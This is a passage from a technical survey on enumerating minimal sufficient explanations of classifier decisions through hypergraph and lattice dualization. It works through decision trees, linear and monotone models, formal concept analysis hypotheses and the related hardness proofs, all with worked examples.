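If T hits all the new edges, it carries over to the next step unchanged. Otherwise, adding feature i hits all of them. The result is still minimal, because the older features keep their critical edges, none of which contains i. Every partial set therefore grows into at least one complete solution. The program must also try hitting the new edges with older features, but it needs to add at most one feature per new edge, which gives about nᵈ combinations for d new edges. To avoid duplicates, the program accepts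 each set from only one of the partial sets that could lead to it.

In the running example, no edge lies within features 1 and 2, so T is empty at first. Feature 3 adds the edges {1,3} and {2,3}, and {3} and {1,2} each hit both. Feature 4 adds the edges {1,4} and {2,4}. The set {3} grows to {3,4}, while {1,2} already hits both new edges. This method never generates the partial set {1,3}, which led to wasted work in Berge multiplication and in the depth-first search.

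This method only needs some order of the features in which few edges end at each one. The smallest bound that any order achieves is the hypergraph's weak degeneracy, d. *Hypergraph dualization with FPT-delay parameterized by the degeneracy and dimension* (2023) gives a delay of n^(O(d)). For example, if the contrastive sets are {1,2}, {1,3}, …, {1,40}, feature 1 has degree 39, but putting it first in the order leaves only one edge ending at each later feature, so the weak degeneracy is 1.

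Low treewidth also gives polynomial delay. For a hypergraph with n features, m edges and treewidth w, an older algorithm has a delay that grows like n^(w+1) and needs memory in proportion to the output. *Enumeration of Minimal Hitting Sets Parameterized by Treewidth*, by Kenig and Mizrahi, removes both drawbacks. Their program first builds a data structure for checking whether a partial choice of features extends to a minimal hitting set. A backtracking search then makes this check before each choice to avoid dead ends, and its delay is proportional to (n + m)w.

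The preparation takes time proportional to (n + m)w · 5^(2w). The last factor is 625 when w is 2 but about 95 trillion when w is 10, so the method suits only hypergraphs that are very close to trees. Twenty disjoint pairs are an ideal case, since the treewidth is 1 and the million minimal hitting sets can be listed with almost no delay between them.

### Decision trees

All four measurements require the contrastive sets, which can themselves be hard to find. In a decision tree, however, the leaves of other classes are enough to find them. For each such leaf, the features whose values in the instance violate a condition on the path to it form a contrastive set, because changing them suitably moves the instance to that leaf. (Leaves whose own conditions contradict one another can be ignored.) Any change that alters the output must lead to one of these leaves, so it must include all the features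 in that leaf's set. Discarding every set that contains a smaller one therefore leaves exactly the minimal contrastive sets.

The running example can be written as a tree with seven leaves. It tests feature 1 first, then feature 2 if feature 1 is 1, and then features 3 and 4 if the output is still undecided. Four leaves have output 0. The table shows the sets these leaves give for the instances 1111 and 1110, which both have output 1.

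| Path to a leaf with output 0 | Set for 1111 | Set for 1110 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | {1,3} | {1,3} |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | {1,4} | {1} |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | {2,3} | {2,3} |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | {2,4} | {2} |

For 1111, all four sets are minimal, and their minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {3,4}, as before. For 1110, the sets {1,3} and {2,3} are not minimal because they contain {1} and {2} respectively. The only minimal sufficient set is then {1,2}.

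A decision made by a decision tree has at most as many minimal contrastive sets as the tree has leaves of other classes, and none of these sets is larger than the tree's depth. Because the hypergraph of these sets is small and quick to build, Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithm lists the minimal sufficient sets of any decision tree in quasi-polynomial time. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proposes the same two-stage method for explanations that use only conditions on the instance's own path.

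If the depth is bounded, so is the edge size, and the listing takes incremental polynomial time. But *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* shows that one input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets even when the tree's depth grows only logarithmically with its size. The exponent in the time bound also rises with the depth, so the guarantee is of little practical use for a tree of depth 15.

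*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) proves that an output-polynomial algorithm for listing the minimal sufficient sets of decision trees of unbounded depth would give one for listing the minimal hitting sets of every hypergraph. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, which Brunner and colleagues still consider plausible, the quasi-polynomial guarantee cannot be improved to an output-polynomial one for all decision trees.

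The same guarantees hold for a random forest with a fixed number of trees, because the forest can be merged into a single tree, as Ordyniak and colleagues do to test sufficiency. The merged tree's depth is at most the sum of the original trees' depths, but its size limits the method to very small forests.

### Linear models

For linear models with two classes, a program can list the minimal sufficient sets with polynomial delay, without computing any contrastive sets. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) starts with the largest drop in score that changing each feature could cause. A set is sufficient when changing all the features outside it cannot lower the score enough to change the decision. Equivalently, the largest drops for the features in the set must add up to at least a certain threshold.

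Naive Bayes classifiers fit this description too. They multiply one probability per feature, so taking logarithms turns the comparison between two classes into a sum. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or older from which of four radio stations the listener likes. For a listener who likes only stations 1 and 3, it predicts "young" with a margin of 2.56. Changing the answers for stations 1, 2 and 4 would lower the score by 6.43, 5.90 and 2.49. The answer for station 3 is already the less favourable one, so changing it cannot lower the score. Stations 3 and 4 can be free together, since 2.49 is just below the margin, but freeing station 1 or 2 could flip the prediction, so the only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}.

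To list many sets, the program sorts the features from the largest contribution to the smallest and decides on each in turn:

1. Take the next feature and add its contribution to the total.
2. If the total reaches the threshold, report the set.
3. Otherwise continue with the next feature.
4. After a report, go back to the most recent feature taken and skip it instead, but only if the features after it could still bring the total to the threshold. If they could not, go back further.

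Suppose every feature of the instance is 1 and the model outputs 1 if 5x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄ + x₅ is at least 9. Then the contributions are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the threshold is 9.

| Last feature skipped | Most the total could still reach | Running total | Set reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 5, 9 | {1,2} |
| 2 | 11 | 5, 8, 10 | {1,3,4} |
| 4 | 9 | 5, 8, 9 | {1,3,5} |
| 1 | 10 | 4, 7, 9 | {2,3,4} |

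The program rejects every other skip. For example, if it takes feature 1 and skips both 2 and 3, the total can reach only 8.

Every set the search reports is minimal because it takes features in sorted order. The last feature taken has the smallest contribution in the set, and the total was below the threshold without it, so removing any other feature also brings the total below the threshold. The search finds every minimal set, since adding the features of such a set in sorted order reaches the threshold only at the last one. The program checks each skip in advance, so it never enters a branch without a solution, and the delay between reported sets grows only as n log n. No minimal set has fewer features than the first one reported.

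Linear models can be easy to explain even when their hypergraphs score poorly on the measurements above. Suppose 21 features have equal weight and the output is 1 when at least 11 of them are 1. If every feature of the instance is 1, the minimal contrastive sets are all 352,716 groups of 11 features. These sets have VC-dimension 10, and the dimension is higher for similar models with more features. The direct search still finds each new set after a short delay.

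The same search works for any additive model with two classes, including neural additive models, once a verifier has found the lowest score each feature can contribute. Listing then needs no more verifier calls. With three or more classes, the predicted class must outscore each rival separately. The contributions can rank differently in each comparison, so one sorted order is not enough for the argument.

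### Monotone classifiers

For a monotone classifier, the deletion procedure finds one minimal sufficient set with two evaluations per feature. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a grading rule. The final mark is the higher of a weighted average (30 percent quiz, 60 percent exam, 10 percent homework) and the mark for an optional project. A mark of at least 9 earns an A. A student with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and no project gets an A, and eight evaluations show that the quiz and exam marks alone guarantee it.

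Listing all the sets can nevertheless be hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision of a monotone classifier with N features, for even N, has more than N/2 minimal sufficient sets. They build a classifier from a logical formula with k variables:

- Each variable p gets two features, one for "p is true" and one for "p is false", so N = 2k.
- The output is 1 if both features of some variable are 1, or if every clause of the formula contains a literal whose feature is 1.
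- The instance has every feature equal to 1.

The classifier is monotone, because setting more features to 1 can only help satisfy these conditions. The two features of each variable are together sufficient, which gives k minimal sufficient sets. (The proof leaves out formulas in which one literal occurs in every clause, since these are trivially satisfiable and a single feature would be sufficient.) Any other minimal sufficient set contains at most one feature per variable and makes every clause true, so it describes a satisfying assignment. A further set therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

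For example, take the clauses "p or q" and "not p or not q". Each variable's two features form a sufficient set. There are two more, "p is true, q is false" and "p is false, q is true", which are the satisfying assignments. Adding the clauses "p or not q" and "not p or q" makes the formula unsatisfiable, and only the first two sets remain.

This rules out even an output-polynomial listing algorithm unless P = NP. If one existed, we could run it with a time limit, as in the duality test, to find out whether there are more than k sets, and so whether the formula is satisfiable.

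The difficulty arises because the contrastive sets are not given and there can be far too many of them. Testing a set takes only two evaluations. When a formula with twenty variables is unsatisfiable, the classifier has twenty minimal sufficient sets but over a million minimal contrastive sets, because each contrastive set contains one feature from each variable's pair. Confirming that the list of twenty is complete means ruling out every satisfying assignment.

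In practice, the full list can be short for small monotone models. Marques-Silva and colleagues used a SAT solver to list every minimal sufficient and contrastive set for decisions of two monotone models, one trained on car fuel consumption data and the other on diabetes data. Decisions had an average of 2.35 such sets in the first model and 9.09 in the second, and running the classifiers took more than 99 percent of the time. Both datasets have few features, so these results are weak evidence of how the method performs on larger models.

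### Guarantees by model family

| Model family | Guarantee for the full list | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Quasi-polynomial time | None |
| Decision tree | Incremental polynomial time | Bounded depth |
| Random forest | Same as for a single tree | Fixed number of trees; depth also bounded for incremental polynomial time |
| Linear, naive Bayes or additive model | Polynomial delay | Two classes, and the lowest contribution of each feature is known |
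| Monotone classifier | No output-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP | Contrastive sets not given |
| Any model | Incremental polynomial time | Contrastive sets known, with bounded edge size or VC-dimension |
| Any model | Polynomial delay | Contrastive sets known, with bounded degree, weak degeneracy or treewidth |

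## Why lattices described by irreducible elements are harder

So far, any group of features could be an explanation. Some methods allow only certain groups, such as those that match a pattern in the training data. The allowed groups can then form a lattice that leaves out most subsets, and listing the minimal explanations means dualizing a monotone function on that lattice. In the worst case this is much harder than dualizing over all subsets, even though there are fewer candidates, because the lattice can be enormous while its description is short.

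### Tables that describe lattices

Formal concept analysis, a branch of applied lattice theory, describes lattices with tables. A *formal context* is a table with a row for each object, a column for each attribute, and a cross wherever an object has an attribute. Each row is thus a set of attributes. A set of attributes is **closed** if it is the intersection of some of the rows or contains every attribute. The *closure* of a set is the intersection of all the rows that contain it, which consists of the attributes shared by all objects that have every attribute in the set.

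A table with the three rows abc, abd and bcd, where abc is short for {a, b, c}, has eight closed sets. These are the three rows, their pairwise intersections ab, bc and bd, the intersection b of all three, and the full set abcd. The closure of ac is abc, because only the first row contains both a and c.

The closed sets, ordered by inclusion, form a lattice. The meet of two closed sets is their intersection, and their join is the closure of their union. A row that is not an intersection of other rows is a meet-irreducible element, and every join-irreducible element is the closure of a single attribute. A cross means that the row contains the closure of the column's attribute. Removing the table's redundant rows and columns therefore leaves only the irreducible elements and the order between them, which is enough to rebuild any finite lattice. *Space efficient implementation of hypergraph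 dualization in the D-basis algorithm* (2025) also treats attributes as join-irreducible elements, but notes that work in the field typically uses the reverse order, in which they are meet-irreducible.

The description can be much smaller than the lattice. For example, a table with 20 rows and 20 columns might have a cross everywhere except on the diagonal, so each row lacks a different attribute. Every subset of the attributes is then closed, because it is the intersection of the rows that lack the attributes outside it. The table has 400 cells, but the lattice it describes has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 elements.

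*Dualization in lattices given by implicational bases* (Defrain and Nourine, 2020) points out that dualization is easy when all the lattice's elements are listed. A program could discard every element that lies below a maximal false point, then keep the minimal elements among the rest. This takes time polynomial in the number of elements. But the input is only the table, and a table with 100 rows and 100 columns can describe a lattice with 2¹⁰⁰ elements.

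### Minimal hypotheses

Tables of this kind come up in the JSM-method, an early method for learning from examples. *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) traces the method to Viktor Finn, who proposed it in the late 1970s and named it after John Stuart Mill. Mill had argued that if several instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or effect.

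The method starts with positive examples, which have a target property, and negative examples, which lack it. A **hypothesis** is a set of attributes that is an intersection of positive examples and is not contained in any negative example. It is *minimal* if it contains no smaller hypothesis. Babin and Kuznetsov mention applications in pharmacology, where the examples are chemical compounds and the attributes are molecular fragments.

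A hypothesis resembles a sufficient feature set, because every known example that has all its attributes is positive. But a sufficient set has to work for every possible input, whereas a hypothesis has to work only for the known examples. A second difference is that a hypothesis must be closed, meaning it includes every attribute that its supporting examples share. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) describes hypotheses as implications whose premises are closed.

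Kwuida and Ignatov illustrate the method with eight bank clients, four of them positive examples and four negative:

| Client | Gender | Age | Education | Salary | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | male | young | higher | high | + |
| 2 | female | middle | special | high | + |
| 3 | female | middle | higher | average | + |
| 4 | male | old | higher | high | + |
| 5 | male | young | higher | low | − |
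| 6 | female | middle | secondary | average | − |
| 7 | female | old | special | average | − |
| 8 | male | old | secondary | low | − |

The minimal positive hypotheses are {high salary} and {female, middle-aged, higher education, average salary}. The minimal negative hypotheses, which the method finds by swapping the roles of the two classes, are {secondary education}, {male, low salary} and {female, old, special education, average salary}. A new client is classified as positive if their attributes contain a positive hypothesis and no negative one. A young woman with special education and a high salary is therefore classified as positive. An old man with secondary education and a high salary matches both a positive and a negative hypothesis, so the examples provide contradictory evidence about him.

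The longer positive hypothesis shows the effect of closure. No negative client is a woman with higher education, so {female, higher education} is enough to separate client 3 from the negative examples. But client 3 is the only positive example with both attributes, so the closure of this set is client 3's entire row. An old woman with higher education and an average salary therefore matches no hypothesis, and the method leaves her unclassified.

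Finding one minimal hypothesis is easy. An algorithm can start with the set of all attributes and go through the positive examples, intersecting the current set with each example unless the result would be contained in a negative example. One pass is enough, for the same reason as in the deletion procedure.

### What closure removes

Suppose the three rows of the table, abc, abd and bcd, are the positive examples, and the negative examples are bc and ad. Of the eight closed sets, b and bc are not hypotheses because they are subsets of the negative example bc. The other six are hypotheses, and the minimal ones are ab and bd.

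Without the closure requirement, we would look for minimal sets contained in neither bc nor ad. Such a set must include a or d to avoid lying inside bc, and b or c to avoid lying inside ad. The four minimal sets are the minimal hitting sets of {a,d} and {b,c}.

| Plain minimal set | Positive examples that contain it | Closure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | abc, abd | ab | minimal hypothesis |
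| bd | abd, bcd | bd | minimal hypothesis |
| ac | abc | abc | contains ab |
| cd | bcd | bcd | contains bd |

The sets ac and cd disappear because every positive example with attribute c also has b. Closing either set adds b, and the result contains a smaller hypothesis.

We can therefore list minimal hypotheses by listing the plain minimal sets with a hitting-set algorithm, closing each one, and discarding duplicates and any closure that contains a smaller hypothesis. This finds every minimal hypothesis. A minimal hypothesis H is not contained in any negative example, so it contains a plain minimal set T with the same property. The closure of T lies inside H and is also a hypothesis, so it equals H.

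However, the plain list can be exponentially longer than the list of minimal hypotheses. Defrain and Nourine show this with a family of lattices that translates directly into positive and negative examples. One such case has forty attributes in twenty pairs, u₁ and v₁ up to u₂₀ and v₂₀. Twenty positive examples each lack one of the u attributes, and twenty negative examples each lack both attributes of one pair.

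As in the earlier model with twenty pairs of features, a plain minimal set contains one attribute from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ such sets. But every positive example has all the v attributes, so every hypothesis contains them too, and the only minimal hypothesis is {v₁, …, v₂₀}. The filter would generate over a million sets to find this one hypothesis, which a single pass over the positive examples would also find.

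### Two forms of the same problem

Babin and Kuznetsov prove that listing minimal hypotheses is equivalent to dualization on a lattice described by a table. The reduction from the first problem to the second adds the negative examples to the table as extra rows and defines a function f that is 0 on every closed set that lies inside a negative example and 1 on all the others. This function is monotone because adding attributes to a set that lies inside no negative example cannot make it lie inside one.

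Adding rows also creates new closed sets, but none of them is a true point of f, because an intersection that uses a negative row lies inside that row, so f is 0 there. The true points are the intersections of only positive examples that lie inside no negative example, and these are exactly the hypotheses. If no such intersection exists, f is 1 only on the set of all attributes, which Babin and Kuznetsov then count as the only minimal hypothesis. The maximal false points are the negative examples that do not lie inside another negative example.

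In the small example, adding the rows bc and ad gives four new closed sets (∅, a, d and ad), for a total of twelve. Six of the twelve are false points and six are hypotheses. The twelve sets are exactly the subsets of abcd that satisfy the rule "if c is included, so is b".

In the other direction, given a table and the maximal false points of a monotone function on its lattice, we can treat the rows as positive examples and the maximal false points as negative examples. The minimal hypotheses are then the minimal true points, so an efficient algorithm for either problem would also solve the other.

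### The hardness theorem

Babin and Kuznetsov's main result is that no algorithm can list the minimal hypotheses of every table in output-polynomial time unless P = NP. They prove it by reduction from the satisfiability problem for formulas with clauses of any size. The result also holds for dualization on lattices given by tables of irreducible elements, because that problem is equivalent to listing minimal hypotheses.

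From a formula with n variables and k clauses, they build a table with one attribute for each clause and one for each of the 2n literals (the variables and their negations). The examples are as follows:

- For each literal, a positive example has every literal attribute except that literal, and the attribute of every clause that does not contain it.
- For each clause, a positive example has only that clause's attribute.
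- For each variable, a negative example has every literal attribute except the variable and its negation, and no clause attributes.

With the clauses C₁ = "p or q" and C₂ = "not p or not q", the table looks like this:

| Example | C₁ | C₂ | p | not p | q | not q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + for p | | × | | × | × | × |
| + for not p | × | | × | | × | × |
| + for q | | × | × | × | | × |
| + for not q | × | | × | × | × | |
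| + for C₁ | × | | | | | |
| + for C₂ | | × | | | | |
| − for p | | | | | × | × |
| − for q | | | × | × | | |

Each clause attribute by itself is a minimal hypothesis, because it is one of the positive examples and no negative example contains it. This gives k minimal hypotheses, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Any other minimal hypothesis H can contain only literals, since otherwise it would contain one of these k sets. H must also include at least one of the two literals of every variable, or a negative example would contain it.

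We now represent an assignment by the set of literals it makes *false*. The positive examples containing this set are those for the literals it makes true. These examples all share the attribute of a clause exactly when the clause contains none of the true literals, that is, when the assignment violates it. Closing the set therefore adds exactly the attributes of the violated clauses. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the set is already closed and is a hypothesis.

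In the table above, the assignment with p true and q false corresponds to {not p, q}. The examples for p and "not q" have exactly this set in common, so it is closed. The assignment with both variables true corresponds to {not p, not q}. The examples for p and q have this set and C₂ in common, so its closure contains the smaller hypothesis {C₂}. The table has four minimal hypotheses: {C₁}, {C₂}, and one for each of the two satisfying assignments.

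H could contain both literals of some variable. Removing one of them would leave a closed set, because every clause would still contain a literal outside H. A minimal H therefore contains exactly one literal of each variable and represents a satisfying assignment. Further minimal hypotheses exist exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

An output-polynomial lister would therefore decide satisfiability, by the same time-limit argument as for monotone classifiers. If the formula is unsatisfiable, there are only k sets to print. So if the lister prints another set or runs past the time limit for k sets, the formula is satisfiable.

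*Completeness of Canonical Closure Representations Is coNP-Complete* (Babin, 2026) gives three requirements for an argument of this kind: the sets known in advance must be solutions, there must be only polynomially many of them, and they must form the complete list exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. On plain subsets, it is hard to keep the known list short, and the reduction by Kobayashi and colleagues needs more than polynomial time to collect it.

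The closure requirement keeps the list short in Babin and Kuznetsov's construction. Without it, the table has k + 2ⁿ minimal sets, regardless of which literals the clauses contain: the k clause attributes and every choice of one literal per variable. Closing these sets and discarding the non-minimal ones amounts to trying every assignment. Only the positive examples, which define the lattice, encode which literals occur in which clauses.

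Checking whether a given set is a hypothesis takes only a few comparisons with the examples, so the difficulty comes entirely from the structure the program searches. Babin and Kuznetsov also show that the problem is hard only because it is hard to check whether a list of minimal hypotheses is complete. If a program could do this in polynomial time, it could find a missing hypothesis by narrowing the search to the attributes of one positive example at a time, and so list them all in output-polynomial time.

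If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, the construction also rules out much slower algorithms. The total number of rows and columns, d, is at most proportional to the length of the formula, and an unsatisfiable formula leaves only k sets to print. An algorithm that finished in time 2^(d^(1−ε)), for some constant ε > 0, whenever the list had at most d sets would therefore decide satisfiability faster than the hypothesis allows. Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms take quasi-polynomial time on plain subsets, but under this hypothesis no algorithm can do so on all tables.

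### Lattices described by rules

A lattice can also be described by rules, called *implications*, instead of a table. An implication A → b, where the set A is the premise, means that any closed set containing all of A also contains b. In the small example, the single implication c → b describes all twelve closed sets.

Babin and Kuznetsov noted that dualization is also hard when the input describes the lattice by implications. Their argument relied on an earlier result about logical formulas, and the implications it produced included one whose premise could be arbitrarily large. Defrain and Nourine proved that dualization is hard even when premises have size two. With premises of size one, the lattice is distributive and the theorem does not apply.

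Their proof uses a version of satisfiability in which every clause consists of three variables, none of them negated, and the task is to choose a set of variables that includes exactly one from each clause. This problem is NP-complete. The lattice has one element for each variable, one element yⱼ for each clause j, and a special element z. The rules for each clause are:

- Any two of its variables imply z.
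- z and any one of its variables imply yⱼ.
- yⱼ implies z.

For each clause j, one maximal false point contains everything except yⱼ and the clause's three variables. A closed set is therefore a true point when, for every clause j, it contains yⱼ or at least one of the clause's variables.

If a true point contains z, then for each clause it also contains yⱼ, either directly or because z and a variable of the clause imply it. So it contains the set F, which consists of z and all the yⱼ. If a true point does not contain z, then by the rules it cannot contain any yⱼ or two variables from the same clause, so it contains exactly one variable from each clause. The minimal true points are therefore F and one set for every solution of the original problem, which means F is the only one exactly when the original problem has no solution.

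For example, let the clauses be all four groups of three variables from x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Each variable is missing from one clause, and any two variables appear together in some clause, so there is no solution. On plain subsets there are eleven minimal sets: six pairs of variables, four sets containing a variable and the y of the clause it is missing from, and the set of all four y elements. The closure of each contains F, the only minimal true point of the lattice. If we drop the clause {x₂, x₃, x₄}, then x₁ alone is a solution, and {x₁} becomes a second minimal true point.

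Neither hardness result follows from the other simply by translating the lattices, because a short description of one kind may become very long in the other. Defrain, Ohana and Vilmin (2025), in *Translating between the representations of an acyclic convex geometry of bounded degree*, report that each description can be exponentially larger than the other. For instance, suppose there are twenty pairs of attributes and one further attribute x, and the two attributes in any pair together imply x. This takes twenty short rules, one for each pair. The largest closed sets without x contain exactly one attribute from each pair. Each of these sets is an irreducible element and needs its own row, so the corresponding table has more than a million rows.

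Even when both descriptions are short, converting one to the other can be hard. Defrain (2020), in *On the dualization problem in graphs, hypergraphs, and lattices*, considered it unclear whether dualization was equivalent for the two descriptions. In July 2026, Babin proved that checking whether a table and a set of rules describe the same lattice is coNP-complete, using a proof found mainly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. The check remains coNP-complete even when every row of the table is a correct irreducible element, so that the descriptions can differ only if a row is missing. Therefore, unless P = NP, no output-polynomial algorithm can convert between the descriptions in either direction for all lattices. The two dualization problems still reduce to each other, since checking completeness is coNP-complete for both, but a reduction may change the lattice.

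### Ordinary feature subsets

Babin and Kuznetsov's theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no output-polynomial algorithm works for *every* table. It leaves open how hard any particular kind of table is, so it does not rule out listing ordinary minimal sufficient sets in output-polynomial time. When any subset of the features can be an explanation, the lattice is the Boolean lattice of all subsets, which needs no implications and whose table has crosses everywhere except on the diagonal. Once the contrastive sets are known, Fredman and Khachiyan's Algorithm B solves the Boolean case in quasi-polynomial time, and the known evidence against an output-polynomial algorithm for this case depends on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

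The theorem matters when an explanation must meet extra requirements, such as closure, which means including everything that its supporting examples share. Whether such a requirement makes listing hard depends on the lattice it produces. For the tables built from formulas, a program can list all k + 2ⁿ minimal sets with almost no delay between them when closure is not required, but when it is, even deciding whether there are more than k minimal sets is NP-complete.

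## Telling which lattice an explanation problem has

An analyst can usually tell from the form of the explanations whether the hardness theorem for general lattices is a concern. In the table below, a *chain* is an ordered collection in which any two elements are comparable, such as a scale of ages. An element of a *product of chains* consists of one element from each of several chains.

| What an explanation may be | Lattice | Listing, once the maximal false points are known |
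|---|---|---|
| Any set of features | Boolean | Quasi-polynomial time |
| Any set of allowed values for each feature | Boolean | Quasi-polynomial time |
| A range of values for each ordered feature | Product of chains, which is distributive | Quasi-polynomial time |
| A set of features closed under rules with one premise each | Distributive | Quasi-polynomial time |
| A set of features closed under rules with two or more premises | Possibly not distributive | No output-polynomial algorithm for every case unless P = NP |
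| A pattern closed over a data table | Possibly not distributive | No output-polynomial algorithm for every case unless P = NP |

In all six cases, moving up the lattice restricts the input further, so sufficiency is still monotone.

### Ranges of values

A minimal sufficient set fixes each of its features at one exact value, although a range of values might have the same effect. Suppose a bank sorts incomes into low, medium and high. It rejects everyone with a low income, and applicants with a medium income who have defaulted on a loan. An applicant with a high income and no default has only one minimal sufficient set, {income}. If explanations can use one-sided ranges instead of exact values, the applicant has two minimal explanations, "high income" and "at least a medium income and no default". The conditions on income form a chain of three elements (no condition, at least medium, high),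 and the conditions on defaults form a chain of two (no condition, no default).

The minimal contrastive sets don't contain enough information to list these explanations. In the bank example, the only such set is {income}, but a program also needs the fact that a medium income with a default leads to rejection. The maximal false points of the product of chains contain this information, because they correspond to the nearest inputs with a different output.

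Two-sided ranges also give a product of chains. Every range must contain the instance's own value, so its lower and upper ends can move independently, and each feature contributes two chains. Without this requirement, intervals form a lattice that is not distributive. If the values form a hierarchy, such as city, region and country, only the path upwards from the instance's own city matters, and this path is a chain. For unordered values such as colours, treating each excluded value as a separate point gives a Boolean lattice.

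*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from one minimal sufficient set and widens the allowed values of its features as far as possible. It uses the grading rule from the monotone classifier example, where the final mark is the higher of the project mark and a weighted average (30 percent quiz, 60 percent exam, 10 percent homework). A final mark of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B, and the only minimal sufficient set is {quiz, project}. Widening the ranges in steps of 0.2 keeps the grade at B for quiz marks from 0 to 6.6 and project marks from 7 to 8.8.

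If all marks are whole numbers, this decision has eighteen minimal explanations with ranges. The project mark must be at most 8, and there are three ways to keep the weighted average below 9:

- a quiz mark of at most 6
- a quiz mark of at most 7 and a homework mark of at most 8
- a quiz mark of at most 8 and a homework mark of at most 5

There are six ways to keep the final mark at 7 or above. One is a project mark of at least 7, and the other five set minimums for the other marks, such as 10 in the exam and at least 4 in the quiz. Any of the three can be combined with any of the six, which gives eighteen explanations. Only one of them restricts just the quiz and the project, and only that one is an inflated explanation under Izza and colleagues' definition.

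They suggest that a program could also start by widening all the features, and that those still restricted at the end would form a minimal sufficient set. This fails in their example. If the program widens the quiz range first while the other marks stay fixed, the range reaches 8.2. Homework can then go no higher than 5.2, so the explanation restricts quiz, homework and project, which is not minimal because {quiz, project} is sufficient.

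Computing a single explanation with ranges is practical for many models. A random forest compares each feature with finitely many thresholds, so the chains are finite. In tests on 38 datasets with forests of 100 trees, Izza and colleagues' program averaged about seven seconds per explanation. Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, replace the step-by-step widening with one optimization for each end of a range. They also propose a version that limits how far the first features are widened, since these can otherwise leave little room for the others. It covers up to 72.60 percent more instances but takes 55.65 percent more time. Both versions return only one of the possible explanations.

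### A rule between two features

In the running example, the output is 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄), and the instance is 1111. Suppose x₁ = 1 forces x₃ = 1, just as owning a house means owning property. Inputs that break this rule cannot occur, so a sufficient set now only has to fix the output for inputs that follow it.

If all subsets are allowed, the minimal sufficient sets are now {1,2}, {3,4} and {1,4}. The new one, {1,4}, is sufficient because fixing feature 1 also fixes feature 3. If we require every explanation that includes feature 1 to include feature 3, only twelve of the sixteen subsets are allowed, and the minimal sufficient sets among them are {3,4} and {1,2,3}. Closing {1,4} under this rule adds feature 3, and the resulting set {1,3,4} is not minimal because it contains {3,4}.

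The lattice depends on the instance as well as the constraint. If features 1 and 3 are both 0 in the instance, the rule is reversed, because fixing x₃ = 0 forces x₁ = 0. If feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 1, neither value forces the other, so all sixteen subsets are allowed.

If every constraint relates two yes/no features, the lattice is always distributive, because combining such constraints never produces a rule that needs two premises. When features can take three or more values, combining constraints can produce such a rule. For example, if a colour can be red, blue or green, one feature might rule out red and another might rule out blue, so the two together force the colour to be green.

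### Which list to show

Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by their *coverage*, which is the set of possible inputs that agree with the instance on the chosen features. They keep a sufficient set only if no other sufficient set covers all the same inputs and more. In the example, {1,4} covers 1011 and 1111, while {3,4} covers both of these and 0011 and 0111. Their criterion therefore drops {1,4} but keeps {1,2}, which covers 1110, an input that {3,4} does not cover.

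Coverage-based explanations are closely related to the closed list. One sufficient set covers more inputs than another exactly when its closure is a proper subset of the other's. Each minimal closed sufficient set therefore corresponds to one coverage-based explanation, if we count explanations with the same coverage as one. Here {1,2} and {1,2,3} cover the same inputs.

The closed list can be far shorter than the plain one. In an example adapted from Cooper and Amgoud, a model has 21 yes/no features and outputs the last one, which is 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are 1. For the instance with every feature equal to 1, any ten of the first twenty features form a minimal sufficient set. The last feature alone is also a minimal sufficient set, which brings the total to 184,757. The only minimal closed sufficient set is the last feature alone.

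For most readers of the four-feature example, the best list is probably {1,2} and {3,4}. A program can produce it by listing the closed sets and then removing any feature that the others in its set force. Showing {1,2,3} instead of {1,2} would suggest that feature 3 contributes separately to that explanation. It would also distort formal feature attribution, which scores each feature by the share of sets that contain it. Feature 3 would score 1 instead of ½, while the others would stay at ½.

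The plain list of three is useful to someone who wants to know which facts are enough to check. A clerk who can verify only features 1 and 4 would want to see {1,4}. The shorter lists keep this information, because anyone who knows the rule can close {1,4} and see that the result contains {3,4}.

### Algorithms for distributive lattices

We can handle ranges and single-premise rules the same way. Each threshold becomes a point, and "high income" requires "at least medium income", just as feature 1 requires feature 3. The allowed sets are those that contain everything their points require. As before, let H be the family of edges (the complements of the maximal false points) and L the list of minimal true points found so far.

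Babin and Kuznetsov extended the simpler of Fredman and Khachiyan's two algorithms to these lattices. Their algorithm splits on a point p and looks for a missing set X in two cases:

- *With p.* X also contains everything p requires. Edges that contain any of these points disappear, and the listed sets lose the points.
- *Without p.* X also lacks everything that requires p. The edges lose these points, and listed sets that contain any of them disappear.

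In the running example with the rule, H is {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,4}, and L is {3,4} and {1,2,3}. We split on feature 3. If it is included, the remaining edges are {1,4} and {2,4} and the list becomes {4} and {1,2}, which is a dual pair. If feature 3 is left out, feature 1 must be left out too. The edge {1,3} is then empty, so no set can hit it and nothing is missing from L in this case.

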